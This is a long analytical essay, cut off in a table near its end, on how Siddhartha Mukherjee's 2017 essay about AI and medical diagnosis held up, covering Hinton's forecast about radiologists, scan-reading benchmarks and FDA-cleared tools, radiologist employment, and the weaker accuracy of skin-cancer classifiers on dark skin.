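# Siddhartha Mukherjee's 2017 essay on AI and medical diagnosis: how its predictions held up

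## What the 2017 essay reported and what Mukherjee himself expected

"A.I. Versus M.D.," an essay by Siddhartha Mukherjee in the April 3, 2017, issue of *The New Yorker*, asks how doctors learn to diagnose and whether machines could learn to do it too. Mukherjee is an oncologist at Columbia University. The essay's best-known forecast came from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto whom Mukherjee interviewed. Hinton predicted that computers would outdo radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, within five years or perhaps ten. Mukherjee himself expected a milder outcome.

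### From written rules to learned patterns

The essay opens with trainee doctors looking for early signs of stroke on CT scans. Harriet Hall, a retired family physician who summarised the essay for Science-Based Medicine, writes that one trainee notices a patch that "looks funny" but cannot say why. Later scans show a stroke developing in that spot. The trainee admits that no rule book would have led to it.

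Older diagnostic software relied on fixed rules. Computer-aided detection (CAD), which marks suspicious spots on a scan, usually a mammogram, for a doctor to check, typically works this way. Such a program doesn't learn from use. According to a trade-press retelling of the essay, *AI Systems 'Augment' Human Diagnosticians* (2017), it learned no more from three thousand X-rays than from four. Mukherjee thought poorly of the results because biopsies went up while detection of small invasive breast cancers went down.

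Deep learning systems learn from examples instead of following written rules. Programmers build a neural network, which is a stack of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives from the layer below, giving some more weight than others, and passes the result upward. At first the weights are arbitrary, and so are the answers. In training, the network receives an image with a known diagnosis, and a procedure compares the network's answer with the correct one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many thousands of rounds, the network has learned useful patterns, even though nobody programmed in a description of a melanoma. A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a set of categories, such as "mole" or "melanoma". The essay's main example was a skin classifier from Stanford that scored 72% on a test where dermatologists scored 66%.

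A single percentage like that doesn't show both sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that a test catches, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that it correctly passes. A classifier usually produces a score, and somebody picks the cut-off above which the score counts as disease. Lowering the cut-off catches more disease but also causes more false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people have a scan and 10 of them have cancer. A reader with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity finds 9 of the cancers but also flags 99 of the 990 healthy people, so only one in twelve of those flagged has cancer. "Better than radiologists" could therefore mean more cancers found, fewer false alarms, or both, and Hinton's quoted words don't specify which.

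### What Hinton said, and where

In *AI versus MD*, Mukherjee (2017) reports that Hinton compared radiologists to Wile E. Coyote, the cartoon character who has run off a cliff and has not yet looked down. Hinton called it "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists in five years, but conceded that "it might be ten years". He added that he had said so at a hospital, where it was poorly received.

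Hinton's argument behind the cartoon has two premises. The first is that "any old classification problem where you have a lot of data" will be solved, a line that Donnelly (2017) quotes from the essay in *Knowing how (automated medicine)*. Reading scans looks like such a problem. The second is that deep learning will do better than radiologists "because it's going to get a lot more experience", as quoted most fully in *Is the Singularity Near*, a page on an MRI teaching site. A radiologist sees only so many strokes in a career, whereas a network can train on the archives of many hospitals. The example of the trainee with the funny-looking patch also supports Hinton, though it seems at first to illustrate human intuition. If expertise in reading scans comes from cases and cannot be put into rules, then software that learns from cases is the right kind to acquire it.

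Hinton also had personal reasons to want machines to help with diagnosis. Pearson's *AI think piece* quotes Mukherjee's report that Hinton's wife had advanced pancreatic cancer, and that doctors had first diagnosed his son with melanoma when the lesion was a much less serious skin cancer. "We can do better," Hinton said. "Why not let machines help us?"

Hinton acknowledged to Mukherjee, unprompted, that a deep-learning system has no explanatory power and can grow more opaque as it grows more powerful. Mukherjee took this to mean that the algorithm can solve a case but cannot build one. Hall's summary includes the fair reply that people cannot explain their intuitions either. The trainee could not have justified the suspicion when it arose. But a doctor can then look for a mechanism that would explain the hunch, and Mukherjee thought this step mattered most.

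In the autumn of 2016, before the essay appeared, Hinton said on stage that people should stop training radiologists. Data Skeptic identifies the conference as Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. (Applied Radiology's *Rest assured, you are safe from artificial intelligence* dates a tweet of the remark to October; other accounts date the remark to November.) The economist Joshua Gans was there and recalls that Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, two prominent AI researchers on stage with Hinton, did not object. Looking back almost ten years later, Gans separates Hinton's prediction about what software could do, which was within his expertise, from his advice, which depended on many things outside it. The advice may have done more immediate damage than the prediction. A trainee doctor writing in The New Republic knew at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

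Later accounts have also made the prediction stronger. "Do better than radiologists" is a claim about performance. Gans reads it as AI doing the diagnostic task with no human involved. A forum commenter, in *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, took it to mean that by November 2026 software could fully replace radiologists, regulation aside. Hinton, who now calls the forecast a bad one, told Big Technology in *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026) that he had expected radiologists to have stopped reading scans in about five years. Software could beat radiologists on every test set while radiologists still read every scan, so the claims about performance and replacement need separate checks.

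Others shared Hinton's view. *But Will the Algorithms Have Empathy?*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article that discussed the essay soon after it came out, reported that 69% of attendees polled at an MIT conference on AI expected machines to be the primary interpreters of most medical images by 2020, and more than 95% expected it by 2030.

### Two experts who disagreed

Sebastian Thrun, who had once directed Stanford's AI laboratory, led the skin-cancer work. He had the most striking evidence in the essay that a machine could match specialists, but he did not conclude that it would replace them. He argued that industrial machines had made human muscle a thousand times stronger and that learning machines would do the same for the brain. On this view, a classifier makes a dermatologist more powerful, and the sensible comparison is between doctors with the tool and doctors without it. The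 analogy does not settle whether jobs would be lost, though, since one worker with a digging machine does the work of many with shovels. How many specialists a hospital needs depends on whether demand grows as fast as each specialist's output.

Angela Lignelli-Dipple, chief of neuroradiology at Columbia University Medical Center, disputed a different premise, that reading a scan is a yes-or-no classification. A radiologist reading a stroke patient's scan has to find the clot, but should also notice a small bleed elsewhere in the brain, because a clot-dissolving drug could then be disastrous. The radiologist may also find a tumour that has caused no symptoms.

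Hinton's principle offers a partial answer, because somebody could train a network to classify each of those findings. But the principle holds where data are plentiful, and unexpected findings are numerous and mostly rare. A radiologist's skill also includes noticing something that isn't on any list of findings to look for. Much of the dispute is about how many such findings there are and whether one system could ever cover enough of them.

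### Knowing that, knowing how, knowing why

Mukherjee based his own view on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between two kinds of knowledge. "Knowing that" is knowledge of facts, such as what parts a bicycle has. "Knowing how" is practised skill, such as riding the bicycle, which no child learns from a manual. Mukherjee added a third kind, "knowing why", by which he meant understanding causes.

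He stated the forecast that follows from this most plainly in *Medicine at the Crossroads of Technology and Humanity*, an AAMC interview before the November 2017 meeting of the Association of American Medical Colleges. Computers could already know facts, he said, and he expected deep learning to extend diagnostics to knowing how, for which medicine would "increasingly depend" on it. Doctors would keep knowing why, which meant working out mechanisms, designing experiments and trials, and understanding human beings. This concedes a lot to Hinton, because it gives machines the skill that the trainee showed with the stroke scan and leaves doctors with work that many of them spend little of the day on.

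The essay illustrates the remaining part with a busy dermatologist, who names the rash and then asks whether it appeared when the patient switched shampoo. Near the end, Mukherjee notes that "diagnosis" comes from the Greek for "knowing apart". In the closing lines, which AVC's *The Machine Will See You Now* reproduces, he says algorithms will keep getting better at knowing apart, and suggests that medicine's greatest rewards may come from "knowing together".

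Accounts differ slightly on how firmly Mukherjee ruled out machines replacing specialists. MIT Sloan Management Review says he believed that skilled specialists were not at risk and that machines would likely augment them, at least in the near term. Pearson noted that Mukherjee covered the augmentation view without treating it as settled. Pearson's reading fits the worries that take up the end of the essay.

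Some of these were practical, about what the systems would cost and who would be liable when a computer missed a diagnosis. Others concerned the doctors. Mukherjee asked, "As machines learn more and more, will humans learn less and less?" He compared this to a parent's fear that a child with a spell-checker may never learn to spell. He called it automation bias, and added that drivers with automated assistance may become less alert. His use of the term covers two separate problems. Researchers use automation bias to mean the tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own judgement even when the machine is wrong, which can affect a fully trained expert on the first day with the software. The child who never learns to spell is an example of deskilling, which takes years to appear and means losing a skill, or failing to acquire it, because a machine does the work.

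His last worry was that a system that does only what it has learned to do will not make the kind of chance observation by a clinician that has often led to advances in understanding disease. This worry conflicts somewhat with his own division of labour, in which machines do the looking and doctors ask why. If questions about why arise from looking closely at odd cases, doctors who hand over the looking may have fewer such questions to ask.

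### Mukherjee's statements since the essay

When the AAMC interviewer returned to the "less and less" question, Mukherjee sounded more relaxed than he had in print. He said people would "learn different things", including causes, experiments, new molecules and new systems of care.

In November 2022, Mukherjee told the annual conference of the Radiological Society of North America that the magazine's editors had chosen the essay's headline. He called it "a false title" and said the right word was "with", not "versus". Healthcare Innovation's *At RSNA22, Dr. Siddhartha Mukherjee Predicts How AI Will Evolve Forward* (2022) also describes how he wanted doctors and AI to work together. The doctor and the algorithm would each make a diagnosis at the same time, the two diagnoses would be compared, and the algorithm could ask whether the doctor was sure. In ordinary assisted reading, the doctor interprets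 the image with the AI's output already in view. Mukherjee's approach gives the doctor a chance to form a judgement before being influenced by that output. His plan did not include autonomous reading, where the AI's result stands for at least some patients without a doctor looking at the image.

He was also blunter about the technology than his hosts' report in the RSNA Daily Bulletin suggests. In that report, he presents AI as a useful adjunct and warns that trials with the wrong endpoints would harm patients later. He said the best endpoint is lives saved. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Siddhartha Mukherjee points to problems in Deep Learning* (2023) includes more of his criticism, such as that doctors hesitate because the networks are black boxes and medical training teaches people to ask why. He described a skin classifier that had learned to spot the yellow marks that doctors had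 put on suspicious lesions. The magazine also understood him to mean that current systems still leaned towards "knowing that" and that "knowing how" was the obstacle. He had credited them with more in 2017.

In September 2025, Mukherjee told GZERO World's *Could AI Help Cure Cancer?* (2025) that whether AI already read images better than doctors depended on the doctor. Doctors with many years of experience generally outperformed the systems, he said, but young doctors did not. His explanation, close to Hinton's, was that a doctor starts with one CT scan, while the machine usually starts with 500,000. He cited no studies for either claim. He was almost certain that the future would combine physicians and learning machines. If he is right about young doctors, the spell-checker worry becomes more pressing, because the veterans who still outperform the software learned by reading scans as beginners.

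His most recent remarks on diagnosis are about the limits of what an image can establish. He told McDonough (2026), in *Siddhartha Mukherjee's Evolving View of Cancer*, that a lung lump in a 20-year-old who has never smoked is probably harmless, while a lung mass in a 70-year-old smoker with a cough is much more likely to be cancer. The earlier example shows how much this difference in risk matters. If 200 of the 1,000 people have cancer instead of 10, the same reader flags 180 ill people and 80 healthy ones, so more than two-thirds of those flagged have cancer. He did not mention AI in that interview, but the month before, in WBUR's *Siddhartha Mukherjee on understanding cancer now*, he had suggested using it to score people by genetics, exposures and other risks so that doctors screen those with the highest scores.

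In an undated Masters of Scale conversation, *How AI can unlock life-saving cures*, Mukherjee described training AI on some five million electrocardiograms to find who will develop heart failure five years later. Doctors don't read electrocardiograms that way, so this would be a new skill rather than one taken over from them. The show notes of The General Podcast, also undated, list tacit knowledge among the things that language models still miss and say he argues that the future belongs to clinicians who generate new knowledge.

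Mukherjee now has a stake in the subject as co-founder and chief executive of Manas AI, which uses AI to design drugs. The company does not read scans, but his work there has changed how he judges AI's success. In November 2026 he said that AI will have failed if it does not make medicines faster, cheaper and better, according to Hindustan Times' *Medicine is AI's real test, and India has a historic opportunity* (2026).

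Only Hinton and the conference audience dated their predictions. Thrun, Lignelli-Dipple and Mukherjee named no year, so their claims are harder to refute, and a fair comparison has to account for that.

| Claim | Who made it, and when | When it fell due |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning will do better than radiologists | Hinton, on stage, autumn 2016 | Autumn 2021, or November 2026 at the latest |
| The same claim | Hinton, to Mukherjee, published April 2017 | Spring 2022, or spring 2027 at the latest |
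| Training of radiologists should stop | Hinton, on stage, autumn 2016 | At once; testable by later demand for radiologists |
| Machines will be the primary interpreters of most medical images | MIT conference attendees, about 2017 | 2020 (69% of them); 2030 (over 95%) |
| Learning systems will strengthen doctors and not replace them | Thrun, 2017 | No date |
| Radiology is more than classification, so good classifiers will not cover the job | Lignelli-Dipple, 2017 | No date; testable once classifiers match radiologists |
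| Medicine will depend on machines for knowing how, and doctors will keep knowing why | Mukherjee, 2017 | No date |
| Doctors may defer to machines and lose skills (a worry, not a forecast) | Mukherjee, 2017 | No date |

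## Hinton's forecast: scan reading, cleared tools and radiologists' jobs

Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists follows from his prediction that software would outdo them only if reading scans made up most of the job and demand for scans stayed roughly the same. By late 2026 the prediction had come partly true, but the advice had turned out badly.

### How well AI reads scans on its own

The five years in Hinton's forecast ended in autumn 2021 with little to support it. Two years later, radiologists identified diseases on chest X-rays better than four commercial AI programs in a study led by Louis Plesner of Herlev and Gentofte Hospital in Copenhagen (AuntMinnie, *Louis Plesner talks AI x-ray exam reads vs. radiologists*). Chest X-rays should have been a strong case for Hinton's forecast, since researchers had large public collections of them for training programs.

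AI did better on narrower questions. DAMO Academy, the research arm of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, built several programs that each look for one type of cancer on CT scans. Its stomach-cancer program, Grape, significantly outperformed radiologists, according to the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Its colorectal program, COCA, detected between 86.6% and 88.2% of cancers in real-world testing, according to AJMC's *AI Model Flags Colorectal Cancer on Routine Noncontrast CT Scans* (2026). A third program, PANDA, rechecked the scans of 20,530 people and found 31 pancreatic lesions that doctors had missed.

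These programs read plain CT scans, which are taken without the injected dye that makes organs stand out. Radiologists don't normally look for pancreatic cancer on such scans because they can barely see it, according to *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Doctors usually find stomach cancer with an endoscope. So AI's clearest wins over radiologists came partly on work that radiologists weren't doing. These wins are useful to patients, but they are weak evidence on whether software can take over radiologists' existing job.

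A radiologist's ordinary report covers everything visible on the scan. DAMO's engineers estimated that each single-disease program took two years or more to build, and one of them wondered whether they could get through the list of diseases in a lifetime. So they turned to a general model, RADAR, which they and the First Affiliated Hospital of Zhejiang University's medical school published in *Science* on September 18, 2026. It checks contrast-enhanced abdominal CT scans for 146 findings in 18 anatomical structures.

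According to the developers' data page, *RADAR*, they trained the system on more than 400,000 CT examinations and radiologists' existing reports on them, so nobody had to outline tumours by hand. Earlier attempts to match whole scans with whole reports went wrong because a small lesion is hard to detect among so much normal tissue. RADAR first separates the organs, then learns to match each one with the sentences about it. To check a new scan for a finding, it compares the image of the organ with a description of the finding and a description of its absence, and scores which fits better.

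The main result is an average AUC of 0.913 across the 146 findings, in nearly 40,000 examinations. AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. The average was about 0.895 at eight outside hospitals, and 0.904 for 17 common acute conditions on 27,267 emergency scans. Similar performance at other hospitals is reassuring, because medical AI often gets worse when the scanners and patients change.

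RADAR's developers also gave the scans of 300 patients to 26 radiologists from 14 institutions. On average, RADAR did better than all 15 junior radiologists and eight of the 11 senior ones, according to *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), a report from the Shanghai outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper). The other three senior radiologists did slightly better than RADAR. This is the best evidence for Hinton's prediction on a broad task, and it came about two months before his ten-year limit.

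It still falls short of writing the report. An AUC does not set the cut-offs, and small error rates add up across 146 findings. If a model correctly cleared 95% of the patients who lack each finding, a patient with none of them would still get about seven false alarms on average. According to the paper, doctors in practice also use the patient's complaint, history and laboratory results alongside the scan. RADAR's list of findings is long but fixed, so it only partly addresses Lignelli-Dipple's objection that a radiologist also notices what nobody asked about.

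Other groups are developing similar models. Merlin, an abdominal CT model funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), outperformed a range of similar automated tools despite its general design, according to NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* (2026). The Australian company Harrison.ai built a model that drafts reports from images, earlier scans and clinical notes. In *Harrison.ai Releases Harrison.Rad 1.5* (2026), the company announced that the model had passed the short-case part of the UK radiologists' professional exam, and that no other model it evaluated had done so. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) also uses a benchmark of 105 X-ray cases that the company wrote. Passing the exam is a real achievement, but the company built the model, chose its competitors and wrote one of the tests, which gave it a lot of room to make its results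 look good.

### Radiology's Last Exam

General-purpose chatbots have done worse on scans but have improved faster. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) at Ashoka University in India tested five of them on 50 difficult single-image cases. They chose cases with one clear answer and left out any that needed laboratory results. Each chatbot and doctor had to name the most specific diagnosis, with half marks for a partly correct one. Four qualified radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees 45%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored highest among the chatbots with 30%, and Claude Opus 4.1 got 1%.

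Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's new model scored 51% through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs with more reasoning. The comparison with trainees is less certain than the title suggests. The original paper lists the trainees' score as 45% overall but between 53% and 58% on each of the three types of scan, which averages to about 56%. If the higher figure is right, Gemini only matched the trainees. Either way, the best model's score had nearly doubled since the summer.

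The 2026 version, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases and also scores confidence. A correct answer given with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. This changes the ranking a great deal. For example, with ten points at stake per case, a reader who answers every case with full confidence and gets 120 right and 80 wrong scores 400. A reader who also gets 120 right but says "I don't know" on 60 of the other 80, and is confidently wrong on the remaining 20, scores 1,000.

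Radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Gemini 3 Pro came close to the experts on accuracy alone, so most of the remaining gap comes from confident mistakes. Models built for medicine did worse than the leading general ones, often answering nearly every case and getting many wrong. Scores on the first version of the test rose quickly, so later models may well beat 758.

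A benchmark of hard cases is also a poor measure of performance on a normal working day, when many scans show nothing wrong. But general models can do badly on ordinary scans too. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) tested fast general models that choose an answer without writing out any reasoning. On prostate cancer in MRI scans, one of them reached an AUC of 0.59, barely better than chance, against 0.86 for radiologists. The researchers had to give the models CT and MRI scans as single slices 3 to 10 millimetres apart, and a small lesion can lie between two slices. They did not test the largest models, which would probably have done better.

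Whether AI outperforms radiologists depends heavily on the task. It does better on some searches for a single disease and, in RADAR's reader test, on a long checklist for one part of the body. It does worse than good radiologists on hard cases when confident errors are counted, and no system has been shown to outperform them across the full range of scans a department receives. Hinton's five-year forecast was wrong. His ten-year forecast was also wrong if he meant radiology as a whole, though by much less than many of his critics in 2023 would have guessed.

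### What FDA clearance shows

Companies have turned much of this research into products. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list of AI-enabled medical devices authorised for sale had 1,614 entries after the update of September 4, 2026, and 76% of them (about 1,230) were in radiology. The agency authorised 331 AI devices in 2025, which MedTech Dive reports as a record. A study of three decades of authorisations, covered in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, found that the growth was concentrated in specialties that use many images. Hinton was therefore right about which part of medicine would be the main market for deep learning.

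The list is a poor count of products that could replace a radiologist. The companies with the most entries are GE HealthCare with 130, Siemens Healthineers with 95 and Philips with 58, according to RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors*. All three make scanners, and many radiology products on the list sharpen images, measure organs or move urgent scans up the queue. One cleared product looks for 14 conditions on a single CT scan, but it is a triage tool that changes which scan the radiologist opens first.

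Most devices reach the market through the 510(k) route (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). The maker has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which does not show that patients do better with it. AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* quotes the agency as saying that listed devices have had "a focused review of the devices' overall safety and effectiveness". That review concerns the stated use, so a triage tool can pass it without anyone checking whether it reads scans as well as a radiologist.

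The evidence behind a clearance is usually retrospective, meaning that the maker ran the software on stored scans whose diagnoses were already known. A prospective study tests the software on patients as they arrive, so it can reveal problems with a hospital's equipment or staff that would not show up in stored scans. In a 2021 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Eric Wu and colleagues examined 130 AI devices that the FDA had authorised between 2015 and 2020 and found that 126 had reported only retrospective studies. Their sample is old, and the number of authorised devices has grown many times over since.

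A few tools are allowed to work without a doctor looking at the image. The best-known American example, LumineticsCore, checks retinal photographs only for diabetic eye disease. The FDA authorised it in 2018 under its earlier name, IDx-DR. Europe has gone further in radiology. In September 2026 the German company Vara obtained certification for software that can report normal breast-screening scans in 32 European countries without a radiologist's direct review, according to Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*. Scans it does not judge normal still go to a radiologist.

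US regulators are still working out how to regulate software that writes reports. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. In November, Harrison.ai announced in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) that its report-drafting software had received the FDA's breakthrough device designation. This gives the company closer contact with the agency during review, but not permission to sell the product.

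### Jobs, training places and pay

Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists has held up much worse than his prediction. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, and often six. A doctor who started in 2016 despite Hinton's advice qualified in 2021 or 2022, when employers were competing for staff. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that US programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training places that year, 4% more than the year before. She also reported that vacancy rates for radiologists were at an all-time high. The Mayo Clinic, which uses AI extensively, told *The New York Times* in 2025 that its radiology staff had grown by 55% since 2016, to more than 400 doctors.

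Pay has risen too. The average US radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Mousa cites a different survey that puts the figure at $520,000, about 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by more than a third over that time, so the real increase is closer to a tenth, which is still far from what falling demand would produce.

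The pattern is the same in Britain, which has a different payment system. In its 2024 census, the Royal College of Radiologists estimated the shortfall of consultant radiologists at 29% and forecast that it would reach 39% by 2029. The college represents radiologists, and it measures the shortfall against its own estimate of need, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

The Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, an American research group with ties to the radiologists' professional body, counted about 37,500 US radiologists in 2023 and projected about 47,100 by 2055. This growth of roughly 26% is a projection of supply, although news stories sometimes present it as a forecast that AI will not reduce the need for radiologists. The projection assumes that the number of training places stays constant and that radiologists keep leaving at the same rate, so in effect it assumes that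 AI changes neither. It does not account for a fall in demand, such as AI halving the need for radiologists in 2040.

Some recent evidence about "radiology jobs" concerns radiologic technologists, who position patients and operate the scanners. Hinton's forecast was about the radiologists who interpret the images. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 technologists, some 600 fewer than would be normal for a labour market of its size. A shortage of technologists could even reduce the work for radiologists, because fewer scans would be taken.

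In 2026 retrospectives on the forecast, Jones and The Decoder describe radiologists as in demand or overburdened, and neither names an employer that has cut radiologist posts because of AI. But a hospital could use AI to leave a vacancy unfilled without announcing it, and outsiders would find that hard to notice during a shortage.

### Why jobs grew while the software improved

The simplest explanation is that rising demand can use up the time AI saves. Suppose reading scans takes 40% of a radiologist's day and AI halves the reading time. The same work then takes 80% of a day, so each radiologist can do 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as much. The hospital would need the same number of radiologists if demand rose by 25%, and 20% fewer if demand stayed flat.

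The 40% is realistic. A 2013 study of radiologists in Vancouver found that they spent about 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on tasks such as talking to other doctors, supervising scans, teaching and carrying out procedures. Halving the reading time is more optimistic, since help from the model cut reading time by 30.7% in RADAR's reader test.

| Share of the day spent reading | Reading time saved | Extra work the same staff can do |
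|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30.7%, as in RADAR's reader test | 14% |
| 36% | 50% | 22% |
| 40% | 50% | 25% |
| 40% | 100% | 67% |

Demand for scans has been strong enough to absorb smaller efficiency gains. The Neiman Institute projected that population growth and ageing alone would raise US imaging use by 17% to 27% by 2055, depending on the type of scan. Doctors may also order more scans per patient if AI makes reading cheaper or faster. Radiology departments are already under heavy pressure. The Zhejiang hospital that helped to build RADAR takes 4,000 to 5,000 CT scans a day, and its head of radiology, Xiao Wenbo, told 新智元 that even a senior doctor needs 20 to 30 minutes to read an abdominal one. Her colleagues responded to RADAR by asking how soon they could have it.

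In the last row of the table, by contrast, software does all the reading, and demand would have to rise by two-thirds to keep the same number of radiologists busy. Liability, payment and regulation matter mostly because they keep hospitals from letting software read alone. A radiologist who signs a report takes responsibility for it, but no comparably settled rule determines who pays when software alone misses a tumour. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, pays a fee for a physician's interpretation. Federal rules on mammography require a qualified physician to interpret the images. A hospital that let software read alone would save doctors' time but could lose income and take on legal risk.

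These barriers can explain why radiologists still read the scans, but not why hospitals wanted more radiologists than before. Rising demand explains that better. Regulation is also not the only obstacle, since the best general models still make confident mistakes on hard cases. Vara's certification should help distinguish between these explanations. If European screening programmes adopt autonomous reading and need fewer radiologists, regulation was holding back a reduction in jobs. If they are allowed to use it but still have doctors read the normal scans, the obstacle is trust, liability or cost.

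### Hinton's revision in 2025

In May 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He expected AI and radiologists to read most medical images together, which would make radiologists more efficient.

The best case for Hinton rests on events after his forecast. Over about a year, general models went from scoring 30% on a hard radiology test to nearly matching experts' raw accuracy on its successor, a single model outscored most of the radiologists who took the same abdominal CT test, and a European certifier allowed software to report some scans on its own. Also, a doctor who begins radiology training in 2026 may still be working in 2060, and the past decade's shortage of radiologists is weak evidence about demand for them in the 2050s. One economist quoted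 by Quiroz-Gutierrez had a similar reservation, expecting most jobs to be fairly safe unless AI makes a "quantum leap" towards general intelligence.

The argument against Hinton is that calling him "right about the direction" leaves out the part of his forecast that could be tested. Almost nobody in 2016 denied that software would get better at reading scans. His remark became famous for its short deadline and the advice that came with it, and both proved wrong. If he was speaking only about image analysis, he also had no grounds for telling hospitals to stop training radiologists, who spend much of their day on other work. Lignelli-Dipple had made much the same objection in 2017.

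Hinton's revised view is much closer to Thrun's, that the machine will make specialists more productive. This view is probably right for the next few years. After that, the number of radiologists will depend on how many scans software is allowed to report without a radiologist, and on whether demand for scans keeps growing faster than that number.

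## Skin cancer classifiers and their accuracy on darker skin

Mukherjee's main evidence that software could match specialists was a study of skin photographs, *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, which Andre Esteva, Thrun and colleagues at Stanford published in *Nature* in 2017. Other groups have since built classifiers that do as well as dermatologists on similar photographs. Researchers have also found that accuracy can fall sharply, sometimes to the level of guessing, when the skin is dark or the disease is uncommon.

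### What the 72% measured

Esteva's group started with Inception v3, a Google network already trained to sort 1.28 million everyday photographs into 1,000 categories, according to *The Possibility of Deep Learning-Based, Computer-Aided Skin Tumor Classifiers*. Such a network already responds to edges, textures and colours. The group then trained it further on most of its 129,450 skin images, which covered 2,032 diseases, to adjust its weights towards features that distinguish one skin condition from another. This second stage, known as fine-tuning, needs far fewer images than training a network from scratch.

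The essay's figures of 72% for the network and 66% for dermatologists came from a task with three possible answers: a benign growth, a malignant growth, or something other than a growth, such as a rash. Random guessing would score 33%. Only two dermatologists took this test, and each scored about 66%. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* reports that the network's lead almost disappeared with nine categories, at 55.4% against about 54%. Dermatologists had labelled these images, often without a biopsy to confirm the diagnosis, and Esteva's group called the comparison inconclusive for that reason.

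A separate test, using 376 images with biopsy results and a panel of 21 dermatologists, provided better evidence. For each image, the dermatologist chose whether to send the patient for a biopsy or treatment, or to reassure them. Each dermatologist's answers gave one sensitivity and one specificity, whereas the researchers could move the network's cut-off and plot every combination it could reach as a curve. Most of the dermatologists' results fell below that curve, so the network could have caught more cancers than they did with no more false alarms.

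That result is impressive, but the question was narrow because someone had already chosen and photographed each lesion. In a clinic, a dermatologist decides which of a patient's many moles to examine, touches it, and asks whether it has changed. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions* argues that lacking such information probably limits the accuracy of any image-only system. Photographs can also contain misleading clues, such as the yellow marks Mukherjee described in 2022. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that the best algorithm in a 2019 international challenge had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each diagnosis) of 82.0% on familiar images but 58.8% on a set closer to the variety seen in clinics.

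*Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* points out that outsiders could not reproduce the result from Esteva's group, because the group did not release its images or test the classifier on a public benchmark. Outsiders also could not check how well the classifier worked on dark skin.

### How a classifier fails on dark skin

If only two training images in every hundred show dark skin, a network can do badly on both and still have a low average error, so training does little to correct its mistakes on dark skin.

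Some conditions also look different on dark skin. The bull's-eye rash of Lyme disease is red or pink on light skin but may be brown, black, purple or off-white on dark skin. Eczema tends to be red on light skin and purple on dark. A network that has learned to rely on redness can miss both on dark skin. If doctors label the training images by eye and misjudge dark skin more often, more of the labels for those images will be wrong, and the network will learn to repeat the mistakes.

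Developers often cannot tell that any of this has happened, because images often lack a skin-type label. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* reports that just 2.1% of images in the datasets examined had one. Researchers usually sort patients by Fitzpatrick skin type, which runs from I (always burns) to VI (deeply pigmented). The scale describes how skin reacts to sunlight, so it is only a rough measure of colour.

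A single overall score can conceal poor accuracy on dark skin. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 cancers, 900 on light skin and 100 on dark skin, and a classifier has 90% sensitivity on light skin and 60% on dark skin. It catches 810 cancers on light skin and 60 on dark skin, or 870 in all. Its overall sensitivity is therefore 87%, close to the 90% for light skin. But patients with dark skin have a tenth of the cancers and nearly a third of the missed ones (40 of 130).

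### The Diverse Dermatology Images study

In *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues built a test set to measure this gap. They searched ten years of Stanford records for biopsied lesions on patients with skin types V and VI. They matched each one, as far as possible, with a lesion of the same diagnosis on a patient of type I or II, of the same gender and similar age. The set had 208 images of light skin (49 cancers), 207 of dark skin (48 cancers), and 25 of types III and IV. (The version they published in *Science Advances* in 2022 has 656 images.) Because the diagnoses match, a difference in scores is hard to attribute to one group having diseases that are harder to diagnose.

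Of the three programs tested, DeepDerm provides the closest thing to an outside check on the classifier in Mukherjee's essay, because it uses Esteva's method and some of the same training data.

| Program | AUC on its original test | AUC, types I–II | AUC, types V–VI | Cancers caught, types I–II | Cancers caught, types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 41% | 12% |
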